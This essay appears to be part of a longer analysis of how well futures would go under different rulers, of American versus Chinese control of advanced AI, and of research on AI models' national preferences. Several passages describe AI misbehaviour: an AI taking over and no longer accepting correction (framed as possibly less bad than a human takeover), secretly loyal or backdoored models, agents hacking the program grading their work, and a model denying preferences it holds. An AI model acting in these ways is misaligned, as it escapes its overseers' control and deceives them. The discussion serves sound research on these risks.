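Satiable values are easier to meet, but some are still hard. Suppose someone thinks that a utopia around one star has half the value of the best possible future, and that the same amount of misery is as bad as that utopia is good. If she also thinks that good things elsewhere can't make up for misery, one star's worth of misery among the 10²² reachable stars would stop the future from being mostly great.

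### Whether rulers would come to agree

Even if few possible futures are nearly ideal, rulers might reach one by deliberately aiming for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people with power, given time and AI advisers, would work out what is good and then do it. If they would, even a world dictator might produce a nearly ideal future. Many readers of early drafts believed this, which surprised MacAskill and Moorhouse.

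MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. They argue that people with very different moral views now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty, people will have to decide what to do with it. Someone who values only pleasure might want a life of uninterrupted bliss, which would horrify someone who values achievement.

People also adjust their morals under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler with no equals would feel no such pressure.

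Past moral progress is not very reassuring either. Groups that suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens and people who do not exist yet can't do. A company could also design digital workers that never complained.

AI advisers could correct a ruler's factual mistakes, but politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether to change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that a ruler who learned them would not want to act on them. If no such facts exist, they argue, there is little reason for different people to reach the same moral views through reflection.

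This is a good reason not to expect complete agreement, but rulers may not need it. People who would never agree on the best use of a distant galaxy might all agree to cure cancer and abolish torture. Much of the dispute with Alexander is therefore about whether a future in which everybody lives well is good enough, given how much better it could be.

### What an immensely rich ruler would want

Selfish rulers might still do a great deal of good, because people gain less and less from spending more on themselves. Suppose that when a ruler is spending *c* units on himself, one more unit is worth 1/*c* to him, while a unit given to a good cause is always worth 0.001 to him. He keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away the rest. If he has a million units, he gives away 99.9 percent of them, even though his concern for others is very weak.

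MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very wealthy people would spend most of their wealth on whichever desires take the most to satisfy, but those desires need not be generous. A ruler might want an endless number of blissful copies of himself, more shrines in his honour, or more galaxies than his rival.

Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. They may still want their money to control companies and buy things, so we can't infer from this what someone who owned a galaxy would do. But it is some reason not to assume that wealth makes people generous.

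### Moral trade and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse find one route most promising, and it requires only some of the people with power to have the right values. They could then get much of what they want through moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that each thinks improves the world. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering.

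Suppose 99 percent of power belongs to people who want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and 1 percent to people who want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. If each group took its share of everything, the minority would get 1 percent of the galaxies. If the minority instead gave up its claim to the Milky Way in return for all the other galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

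Trade works less well between two groups with linear values, because each wants every galaxy for its own purpose. Sometimes one use can satisfy both. If one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, for example, both may be satisfied by a society that is blissful and wise. But groups that seem similar can be the hardest to reconcile. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

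Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture millions of them unless he gives her what he owns. Suppose people spend 99 percent of all resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out such threats. If good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 98 percent of the best one. If the bad things count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might lose most of their resources to people more willing to make threats.

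Whether it is better for many to hold power than few therefore depends on the rules they bargain under. A law that reliably stopped people from threatening one another would be very valuable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether everyone would accept such a law or whether it would last.

### What could block a good outcome

Even people with good values who were ready to trade could fail to achieve the best futures. Humanity might go extinct first, or competition might lead to a future that no one chose. Some false belief might spread because it discourages people from questioning it. Early lock-in could also make a mistake permanent.

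Majority rule can block good futures too. A majority might ban something it hardly cares about, even if a minority values it more than anything else. If a very small group holds power, it may include nobody with the right values, and so nobody who would bargain for them.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. This average over possible futures could mean that nearly every future is worth 7 percent of the best one, or that there is a 7 percent chance of a future close to the best and the rest are worth almost nothing.

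The estimate is a considered judgement, not a calculation, and it rose at least fivefold without any new observations. It also depends on taking linear values seriously. Someone with satiable values who lets good things make up for bad ones might put the value of a future without extinction at 80 percent, and would then worry much more about extinction than about which humans held power.

### What another five points of power are worth

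These arguments help estimate the value of a small difference in power. Suppose a group's share of power rises from 50 to 55 percent, and the group thinks that everything its rivals do with their share is worthless. If the group's values are linear, the percentage of its ideal future's value that it gets equals its share of resources, so the increase is worth five percentage points of that value.

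Suppose a group with satiable values gets *s*/(*s* + 1) of everything it wants when it holds *s* percent of resources. It then gets half of what it wants with 1 percent of resources and 91 percent with 10 percent. Increasing its share from 50 to 55 percent raises what it gets only from 98.0 to 98.2 percent.

Both answers assume that each side keeps its share, which would not be true in a winner-takes-all competition.

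| What happens to the shares | Gain with satiable values, in points | Gain with linear values, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its share | 0.2 | 5 |
| Winner takes all, and each side's chance of winning equals its share | About 5 | 5 |
| Winner takes all, and the stronger side always wins | About 50 | 50 |

In the last row, two equal sides each have a 50% chance of winning, and the extra five points raise one side's chance to 100%. This is what people fear when they talk about a decisive strategic advantage. For a group with satiable values, the same small lead is worth almost nothing if both sides keep their shares, but about half of everything if the winner takes all. Such a group should care far more about preventing a winner-takes-all competition than about gaining a few points of power.

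The group may also see some value in what a rival would do. If a unit of resources is worth 90 percent as much in the rival's hands as in the group's own, every figure in the linear column falls by 90 percent. Five extra points of power are then worth only half a point when both sides keep their shares.

An adviser can hold the national view and still care little about a small lead. If adviser A wants her compatriots to be safe and comfortable, her values are satiable, meaning that more wealth adds little once they have enough. But if she wants her country to have more than every other country, no amount of wealth will satisfy both her and a rival who wants the same for his own. Adviser C may care more about small shifts in power if she wants as many happy minds as possible, though only if the two sides would treat those minds differently.

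### The chance that a ruling group includes the right people

A short calculation shows how much the size of a ruling group might matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 person in 1,000 has the right moral view and would act on it (nobody knows the true figure). If *n* rulers are drawn at random, the chance that none has the right view is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

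| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one has the right view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

If only one person in a million held the right view, a group of 1,000 rulers would have a 0.1 percent chance of including someone who held it. The group would need about 693,000 rulers to have a 50 percent chance.

But on average, people with the right view hold 0.1 percent of the power, whatever the size of the group. With ten rulers, there is a 1 percent chance that someone with the right view holds a tenth of the power. With ten million, about 10,000 such people almost certainly hold a thousandth of it between them.

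If the right view is linear and its holders can't trade, a small ruling group and a large one are worth the same on average. A larger group is better if a small share is enough, either because the right view is satiable or because its holders can trade for most of what they want. Suppose that having at least one representative among the rulers secures 60 percent of the best future, and having none secures nothing. A group of ten then gives an expected value of 0.6 percent, and a group of 1,000 gives 38 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case against concentrating power therefore depends on their claims about trade.

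The same formula applies to people nobody would want in power. If 1 person in 1,000 is a sadist, a group of 1,000 rulers has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. This hardly matters if the others can stop him, but it matters a great deal if each ruler controls weapons or computers that he can use to threaten everyone else. Sharing power helps most when each ruler can protect what she values but cannot coerce everyone else.

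### Choosing between two large nations

If 1 person in 1,000 has the right view in every country, there are about 340,000 such people in the United States and 1.4 million in China, so either country would include many of them if all its people had a say. On this calculation, the important difference is how many people share power after one of the countries wins. With ten people in charge, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one has the right view, and with a thousand the chance is 63 percent, whether they are American or Chinese.

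Suppose the right view were twice as common in one country as in another. Ten rulers from the first country would have a 2 percent chance of including someone who held it, still far below 63 percent. But if trade were impossible, only the average share of power held by people with that view would count, and rule by the first country would be twice as good as rule by the second.

Some people hope that after enough reflection their compatriots would agree with them and foreigners would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible if the best futures are a narrow target, because sharing a culture or even a species doesn't guide people's views precisely enough to bring them all to that target. Strong arguments for the correct view might lead people to agree, but those arguments should persuade people in China as well as in the United States. If this is right, neither country is much more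 likely than the other to reach the very best futures just because of who its people are.

The two nations could still differ greatly in ordinary ways, such as whether people may criticise the government or leave the country. These differences matter most to someone who would be content with a common-sense utopia. They may also affect the chance of reaching the very best futures, since people who can't argue in public are less likely to correct a moral mistake. The calculation leaves out evidence about how the two governments actually behave.

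The calculation also wrongly assumes that rulers are a random sample. Leaders often appoint people who think as they do. If a thousand officials belong to ten factions and everyone in a faction has the same moral view, there are only ten independent draws, and the chance falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. Even with a thousand independent rulers, the chance would be only 9.5 percent if people who seek power were a tenth as likely as others to hold the right view. Selection could also raise the chance, for instance if voters prefer candidates who seem kind and those candidates really are kind.

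### What taking over says about a ruler

Some ways of getting power are more likely than others to put bad people in charge. Suppose 5 percent of the people who could seize power with AI are cruel, and cruel people are 20 times as likely to try as the rest. If everyone who tries is equally likely to succeed, about 51 percent of those who seize power will be cruel.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, uses this kind of reasoning to compare a human who takes over the world with an AI that does. He calls the paper a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its conclusions. He first compares the average human with the average AI, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for honesty and kindness and can watch them much more closely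 than a society watches its members.

But a human or AI that took over the world would not be an average one. Davidson suspects that such a person would be self-obsessed and manipulative, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. He allows that people like this often behave badly to get ahead, and might behave better once they had nothing left to gain. This last point is close to Alexander's point about camps, though Davidson is less willing to assume that the ruler would not be a sadist.

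An AI takeover would also be a bad sign about the AI, because it would mean that attempts to make it safe had failed. Davidson thinks it would mainly show that the AI no longer accepted human correction. Its developers might still have made it care about people, even though they failed to make it obedient. He also expects an AI able to take over to be very competent, and so less likely than a human to make a disastrous mistake. On balance, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

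A critic can object that developers see how AI systems behave when they have little power, and that an AI might behave differently once nobody could stop it. Systems sometimes learn goals that match what their trainers wanted during training but differ from it in other situations. An AI with a strange goal might have no use for people. Most human tyrants want people to obey, admire or at least fear them, so they have a reason to keep people alive, and those people or their descendants might one day recover their freedom. This reason would be weaker if AI companions could satisfy a tyrant just as well.

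Davidson himself pointed out another weakness. He was writing about the chatbots of early 2025, and he warned that later systems would spend much more of their training on tasks that a computer grades automatically. That might reward them for getting results and teach them little about kindness. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they tried to break into the program grading their work, which is the kind of behaviour one would expect from such training. This makes the kindness of earlier chatbots a poorer guide to how later AIs would use power, though it does not show what those agents would do if they controlled the world.

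The comparison also depends on whose good counts. Davidson judges both takeovers mostly by human moral standards. MacAskill describes a possible future in which an AI that cared somewhat about humanity left people a flourishing, self-governing Earth and took the rest of space for itself. Adviser B would want to know how well people lived on that Earth. Adviser C might care far more about the AI's civilisation, because if its members could feel, they might experience nearly all the happiness or misery in that future.

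Someone who rejects Davidson's conclusion can still accept his point about evidence and apply it to countries. A government that gets ahead because its companies build better AI has given little evidence of cruelty, but a general who uses AI to overthrow that government has given a good deal of it, even though he has the same nationality and controls the same AI.

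## Comparing American and Chinese control of advanced AI

Comparing American and Chinese control of advanced AI requires specifying who would control it in each country, because people of the same nationality could use the same AI very differently. The controller could be the whole state, its current leaders, a company, or a few people within any of these.

| Controller | In the United States | In China |
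|---|---|---|
| The state | A president, Congress and courts that can check one another, with regular elections | A party that stands above the legislature and the courts |
| The present government | The Trump administration, whose term ends in January 2029 | Xi Jinping's leadership, which has had no limit on presidential terms since 2018 |
| A company | OpenAI or Anthropic, for example | Alibaba or DeepSeek, for example, with the Communist Party able to step in |
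| A small group | An executive and a few researchers, or a president and a few loyal officials | The seven members of the Party's top committee, or fewer |

The two countries differ most in the first row. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9 in its 2025 report. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index for 2024 gave the United States 7.85 out of 10 and China 2.11. Both sets of scores describe 2024, so they don't reflect changes to American institutions since Donald Trump returned to office. They also measure how a country governs its own people, which may be a poor guide to how it would govern others.

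### Why a national lead may leave the nation out

Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes and fight for them, and those people could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, leaving few people able to refuse. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and have it plan a takeover.

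In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that if the head of an AI company secretly diverted 1 percent of its computing power, he might have the equivalent of a million very clever people working out how to seize control. Davidson also said that a secret loyalty could spread, because AI systems will help build their successors and could pass the loyalty on, eventually to the systems that run weapons. Researchers at Anthropic have trained a model to write secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and to insert flaws when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson thought that the models of early 2025 were too clumsy to keep up such a deception under thorough testing, but he expected later ones to be better at it.

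Mature democracies almost never have successful coups, as Davidson accepts. He counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly in countries with weaker institutions. But if coups fail in mature democracies partly because soldiers and officials refuse to take part, AI could remove that protection. An elected leader can also gradually dismantle the checks on his power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after 40 years of democracy.

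*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "self-coup" for a takeover by people already in office. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a takeover could begin inside a company, with an executive and a few trusted researchers getting unrestricted access to its next AI system. Citizens could also lose their influence without a coup. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government with automated police and surveillance might predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on it.

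An American lead is therefore worth less if American institutions might not survive it. Suppose adviser B gives 100 points to a future under working American institutions and 60 to a future under a small group that answers to nobody, whichever country the group comes from. If a Chinese lead would certainly mean rule by a small group and American institutions would certainly survive an American lead, then an American lead is worth 40 points more than a Chinese one. If American institutions have only a 50 percent chance of surviving, the difference falls to 20 points.

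These numbers don't distinguish between small groups, so they overrate some of them. A kind Chinese leader might do far more good than a cruel American one, and neither country's way of choosing leaders reliably keeps cruel people out. The differences between possible leaders within each country may be larger than the average difference between the two countries.

### Who would stop a dangerous AI

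People who dislike the Chinese Communist Party still have a reason to prefer a Chinese lead, because the Party is determined to stay in power. It does not tolerate rival centres of power, and an AI that nobody controlled would be its greatest rival yet. Someone who thinks the Party cares only about power should therefore expect it to try hard to stop such an AI. It could also act quickly, because it doesn't have to win a vote or a lawsuit first. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

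China has also made sacrifices that a country focused only on winning the AI race would avoid. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and its government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from dismissal when AI takes over their jobs. It probably did the first because it wanted Chinese-made chips and the second because it worried about unemployment, and neither decision was about the risk of losing control of AI.

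The main reply is that a government can't stop a danger it doesn't know about, and officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, later named Covid-19. Shortly before he died of it, he told the Chinese magazine Caixin that a healthy society should have more than one voice. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor in Beijing, wrote in February 2020 that a system which punished people for telling the truth had allowed the outbreak to spread. A Chinese engineer who saw a model behaving dangerously would have to tell her superiors privately and hope each of them passed the warning on. An American engineer could also go to a journalist or Congress, though she might lose her job.

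Both arguments could be right, because one is about how fast the leadership would act once it knew about a dangerous AI, and the other is about how soon it would find out. The Party's advantage would matter most if the AI gave months of obvious warning, and least if the early signs were subtle and only junior staff saw them.

Participants in the online debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* disagree about how transparent the two countries' laboratories are. One expects Chinese laboratories to hide more of their mistakes because the state controls the media. Another answers that the leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. A third thinks China has far fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence, and asks which prominent Chinese scientists have warned of human extinction.

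Some influential people in China take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction in July 2023. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), joined Western scientists in Beijing in calling for limits on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. China set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025. None of this shows that Chinese laboratories do as much about the risks as American ones.

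The comparison also depends on the size of the lead. Since the United States is ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would be in a hurry. An American lead could be wide enough to allow a slowdown, if the government and the companies chose to slow down. But the Chinese state could merge its companies' projects and end the race among them. A merger would also put more power in fewer hands, and a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a small group seizing power would have to trust its AI systems without enough people to check them. That would make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself.

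This criterion matters under all three value systems, but it changes their answers by very different amounts. Suppose all three advisers are American and keep their original scores, and the risk of losing control is 10 percent if China leads. Adviser A gives an American-led future 100 points and a Chinese-led one 30, so she prefers an American lead unless its risk is above 73 percent. Adviser B gives them 100 and 90, so she prefers an American lead unless its risk is above 19 percent. Adviser C gives both futures 10 points, so she would choose whichever country was even slightly safer.

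### How people would live

Some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, favour an American lead in advanced AI. They give little weight to the most familiar complaints about China because they are thinking about the very long run.

One objection to Chinese control is that China persecutes Uyghurs and Tibetans. A possible reply is that in the long run, nearly everyone under the Party might be culturally Chinese, so minorities would be a tiny part of a population of trillions. This is a poor defence if minorities are few because the state has forced them to assimilate. It also assumes that the state would not find new groups to persecute.

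Another complaint is that China represses speech. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to do this, much as Scott Alexander argued about the camps in Xinjiang. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, gave people much more economic freedom when the Party badly needed growth to restore its reputation after the Cultural Revolution, but in 1989 he approved the crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square. This suggests that the Party gives people freedom when it needs something from them. If AI could do their work, the Party might need nothing from them and so have little reason to give them freedom.

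The last complaint, that central planning makes countries poor, may be the easiest to discount, because AI could process information that human planners could never handle. Better information might also prevent disasters like the Great Leap Forward, when local officials exaggerated harvests and millions starved.

People also disagree about whether China or the United States would share its wealth more equally. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects China to, because American workers have gained little from decades of growth and China keeps its capitalists under control. Another replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and that American voters can change their government's direction every four years. If AI put most of them out of work, they might soon elect people who promised everyone an income. The argument about voters holds only while elections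 still decide who governs.

Advisers B and C give this criterion weight. Adviser A's compatriots would be foreigners in a Chinese-led world, so when she judges China, she is asking how it would treat foreigners.

### Openness to moral change

The effective altruists' case rests mainly on pluralism. They expect people under the Party to live fairly well, but doubt that a few leaders with one official doctrine would discover and correct their moral mistakes. If the best futures are few and easy to miss, uncorrected mistakes could make the future much worse than ordinary misgovernment would. They also observe that concern for animals and future generations has more organised support in Western countries, and that many moral reforms of recent centuries began there.

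This reasoning is somewhat circular, because people who already hold sentientist or utilitarian views are judging countries partly by how many of their citizens share those views. The doctrine that some people deserve to suffer forever has also had more influence in the West than in China.

The history is also less one-sided, since Chinese thinkers have proposed impartial value systems of their own. In the fifth century BC the philosopher Mozi taught that people should care about other states and families as they do about their own. Around 1900 the reformer Kang Youwei wrote a book in which he imagined a world without nations, where compassion would eventually extend to all living things. But Kang had fled China in 1898, after the Empress Dowager crushed his reform movement and executed several of its members. The complete book appeared only after his death.

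Kang's case suggests that the important difference is how a country is governed, and Taiwan's history supports this. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage but became a democracy, and in 2019 it was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. An American government that silenced its critics would lose the same advantage.

Adviser C gives this criterion the most weight, because present majorities neglect most of the beings she worries about. How much the criterion matters to adviser B depends on whether she wants the best possible future or would be satisfied with a safe and comfortable one. Adviser A may not want her country's values to change at all.

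### A survey about eternal punishment

A ruler with advanced AI could make people suffer for longer than any past tyrant could. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues, reports a survey of how many people might want this. They questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the 1,084 who passed checks for attention and honesty.

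The survey asked whether people should create hell if it did not exist, and asked two similar questions about a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The researchers counted respondents as consistent supporters only if they agreed with such a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Depending on the statement, about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of American respondents met all three conditions.

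The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. People paid to fill in online surveys often hurry, the samples do not represent whole countries, and translation may have changed the meaning. Many answers were also inconsistent. More than half of the respondents in the four non-Western countries agreed with the statement about creating hell, but far fewer passed the full test.

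The Chinese and American respondents also came from different recruitment websites. On the site used for the American sample, 39 percent of Americans were atheist or agnostic. Among Americans on the site used in China, the figure was about 14 percent, which is much closer to the share in the American population. If religious Americans are more willing to endorse hell, the survey understates American support for it.

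A critic argued that because so many Chinese respondents had failed the checks, those who remained might also have been careless. Harris answered that the main results hardly changed when the team dropped the attention checks, and that people clicking at random would rarely pass the combined test. By a rough calculation, they would pass about 4 percent of the time, too rarely for random clicking alone to explain the results.

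The sample is also small. If it were split equally among the countries, each would have about 180 respondents, and a five-point gap between two countries would be within the margin of error of about seven points.

Surveys about torture show how easily such a ranking can change. The World (2016) reports a survey for Amnesty International in which 74 percent of people in China and in India thought torture was sometimes necessary, the highest figure among 21 countries. *Why are Americans more tolerant of torture than other nations?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a 2016 Red Cross survey in which Americans accepted torture more than people in any other permanent member of the UN Security Council, including China. In that survey, 46 percent of Americans said captured enemy fighters could be tortured for information.

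The punishment survey is weak evidence for preferring an American lead, and it is relevant to the outcome only if ordinary people have some say in it. It is stronger evidence that a worrying minority in both countries might misuse absolute power. This should greatly concern advisers B and C, since extreme suffering is terrible whoever endures it. Adviser A has a special reason to worry only if her compatriots might be among those punished.

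### Outsiders and animals

About 96 percent of the world's people are not American and about 83 percent are not Chinese, so most people would be outsiders if either country controlled advanced AI. The United States has recently naturalised between 800,000 and a million people a year, while China naturalises very few. This suggests that the United States has a broader idea of who can belong, but that would not help the billions of people who never move.

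The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang draws on the ancient idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", to argue that political institutions should serve the whole world instead of one state, so that nobody would be an outsider. The scholar William Callahan objects that this could justify a new hierarchy with China at the top. An American leader who promised to bring freedom to everyone would face the same suspicion.

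Neither government's behaviour is very reassuring. In 2020 China imposed a security law on Hong Kong that ended most organised opposition, despite its promise to give the territory a high degree of autonomy until 2047. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court because it objected to their rulings, and AI could make such punishments faster and harder to escape. An American adviser A will care mostly about China's conduct. A Kenyan who holds the national view has to worry about the conduct of both countries, as does adviser B.

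The difference for animals is small compared with how badly both countries treat them. Americans eat roughly twice as much meat per person as people in China, and American federal law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens. China has no general national law against cruelty to animals. But American campaigners can put animal welfare measures to voters, as they did in California in 2018, when about 63 percent voted to ban the sale of eggs and some meat from tightly confined animals. A Chinese leader could impose a similar rule on the whole country, though activists would find it harder to demand one. Animal welfare matters most to adviser C, while adviser B cares about farms only as far as they affect people.

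### The risk of war

There is good evidence that democracies rarely fight one another, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that there is only weak evidence that they are more peaceful in general. We can therefore infer little about the United States and China from the rarity of wars between democracies, because the two countries are not both democracies, whichever of them leads.

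The same essay attributes less than 3 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies, 30 percent to authoritarian governments and 60 percent to totalitarian ones. Totalitarian governments, such as the one in Mao's China, also try to control people's beliefs and private lives. The essay describes the current Chinese government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and far from the fanaticism that makes leaders welcome a war or refuse any compromise.

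Recent history suggests the opposite. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas the United States has fought long ones in Afghanistan and Iraq. However, China had much less ability to fight far from home for most of that time, so its restraint is limited evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. It has also not ruled out taking Taiwan by force.

The size of the lead may matter more than who holds it. A country that is far behind might avoid war because it expects to lose, or it might attack before its position gets worse. Leaders who do not answer to voters may be more willing to take either risk, because other people would suffer most of the harm. All three advisers want to avoid a war between nuclear powers, though adviser A might accept a higher risk of one to keep her compatriots from living under foreign rule.

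### Comparing ideals with records

People on both sides of this debate often compare one country's ideals with the other's behaviour. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant praises America's founding commitment to equal rights and condemns China for its camps in Xinjiang. Another contrasts the wages American workers earn with the hope that Chinese socialism will share wealth fairly.

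| | Ideals | Record |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Equal rights and government by consent | Elected governments and a free press, but also slavery and support for foreign coups |
| China | Common prosperity and an end to exploitation | Hundreds of millions of people lifted out of poverty, but also famine and mass detention |

A fair comparison of the United States and China uses either both countries' ideals or both countries' records. Comparing one country's ideals with the other's record makes the first country look better than it is.

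A harder question is whether a country's ideals should excuse part of its record. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology cites the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people and which the United States encouraged and helped with intelligence. Althaus replies that such crimes violated liberal principles, which is why American officials had to hide them from Congress and the public. By contrast, he says, Leninism recommends putting all power in the hands of one party. Another commenter objects that communists have also condemned Stalin in communist terms, so liberals should not assume that crimes follow from other people's beliefs but not from their own.

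Althaus is right that a free press and independent courts are more than ideals, because they have exposed and stopped real abuses. An account of the American record should include both those successes and how long they took. The US government declassified many of its files on the Indonesian killings, but the largest release came in 2017, more than 50 years after the killings began.

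## Testing which nations AI models favour

In early 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI, chose between lives as though one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. Neither an American who holds the national view nor anyone who counts all people equally would want this. If the result is sound, an AI system can have values that its controller never chose, and comparing governments will not reveal them.

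A model's national preferences matter more as AI takes over the work of officials. If a government used a model to rank requests for disaster aid from twenty countries, a small, consistent preference for some of them could redirect billions of dollars without any minister deciding to. Developers might also train a model towards their own country's outlook and sincerely call it neutral, because all their colleagues share that outlook.

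### Choosing between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured such preferences in five steps:

1. They wrote outcomes such as a given number of lives in a given country.
2. They showed a model two outcomes and made it answer only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.
3. They gave each outcome *x* an average score *μₓ* and a spread *σₓ*, and chose the values that best explained the answers. The chance of picking *x* over *y* is Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)), where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent.
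4. For each country they fitted a curve, *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the scores for different numbers of lives *N*.
5. They worked out how many lives in one country got the same score as one life in another.

For example, suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then scores 2.3. Ten American lives score the same, because ln(10) is about 2.3, so the implied exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life.

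The study covered 23 models and a main list of 500 outcomes, but its best-known exchange rates are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese lives, Chinese lives below Pakistani lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

A later model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), showed a similar pattern. AIgazine's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Sparks Ethical Concerns Over Unequal Moral Weighting Across Countries* reports an analysis by a writer called Arctotherium, in which the model valued a Nigerian life at 10.8 British lives and an American life at 0.59 British lives, or about 18 American lives for one Nigerian life. This is one person's analysis, reported second-hand, so it deserves less confidence than the original study. The Center for AI Safety, where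 most of the *Utility Engineering* team worked, now publishes country comparisons for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These are a better starting point for judging a current model than the GPT-4o results.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

The exchange rates that people quote are less precise than they look, because a modest error in the scores produces a large error in the rate. In the example above, raising the gap between the two countries' scores from 2.3 to 3 doubles the rate from ten to twenty, and lowering it to 1.6 halves the rate to five.

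The question's wording may also be misleading. The model has to pick the "implied state of the world" it would prefer. News of a recovery in Nigeria might imply that Nigerian hospitals are improving, which would be good regardless of that patient's worth. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

Mazeika and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by asking in seven languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions in software logs. The scores hardly changed. But their list of outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. A model can rank such different outcomes consistently even if the small gaps between countries vary.

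Option order also complicates the results. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which option that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers average over both orders, which turns this tendency into a 50–50 split, and they interpret the split as indifference. Their scores predict other answers better after the averaging, which supports this interpretation. However, a model that could not understand the question would also split 50–50.

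Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used a stricter check. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country in each answer. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios met this test in at least 70 percent of the combinations of model and language, though 75 did so in at least half. The main results were in the same direction under either cutoff.

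Even so, there is some evidence that the preferences are real. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option that scored highest in their forced choices more than 60 percent of the time. But giving a written answer is still very different from deciding who gets medicine.

### Where a slant comes from

Companies first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then train it to answer questions helpfully and safely, a stage called post-training. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that large models come to have similar values because of the text collections they are trained on. If so, a controller might find it hard to remove a slant, because they can't change what the internet contains.

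Bladon and Bent compared seven small open models before and after post-training, using English, French and Chinese. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even between China and other countries. Afterwards, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, meaning towards China for Chinese models and away from it for Western ones.

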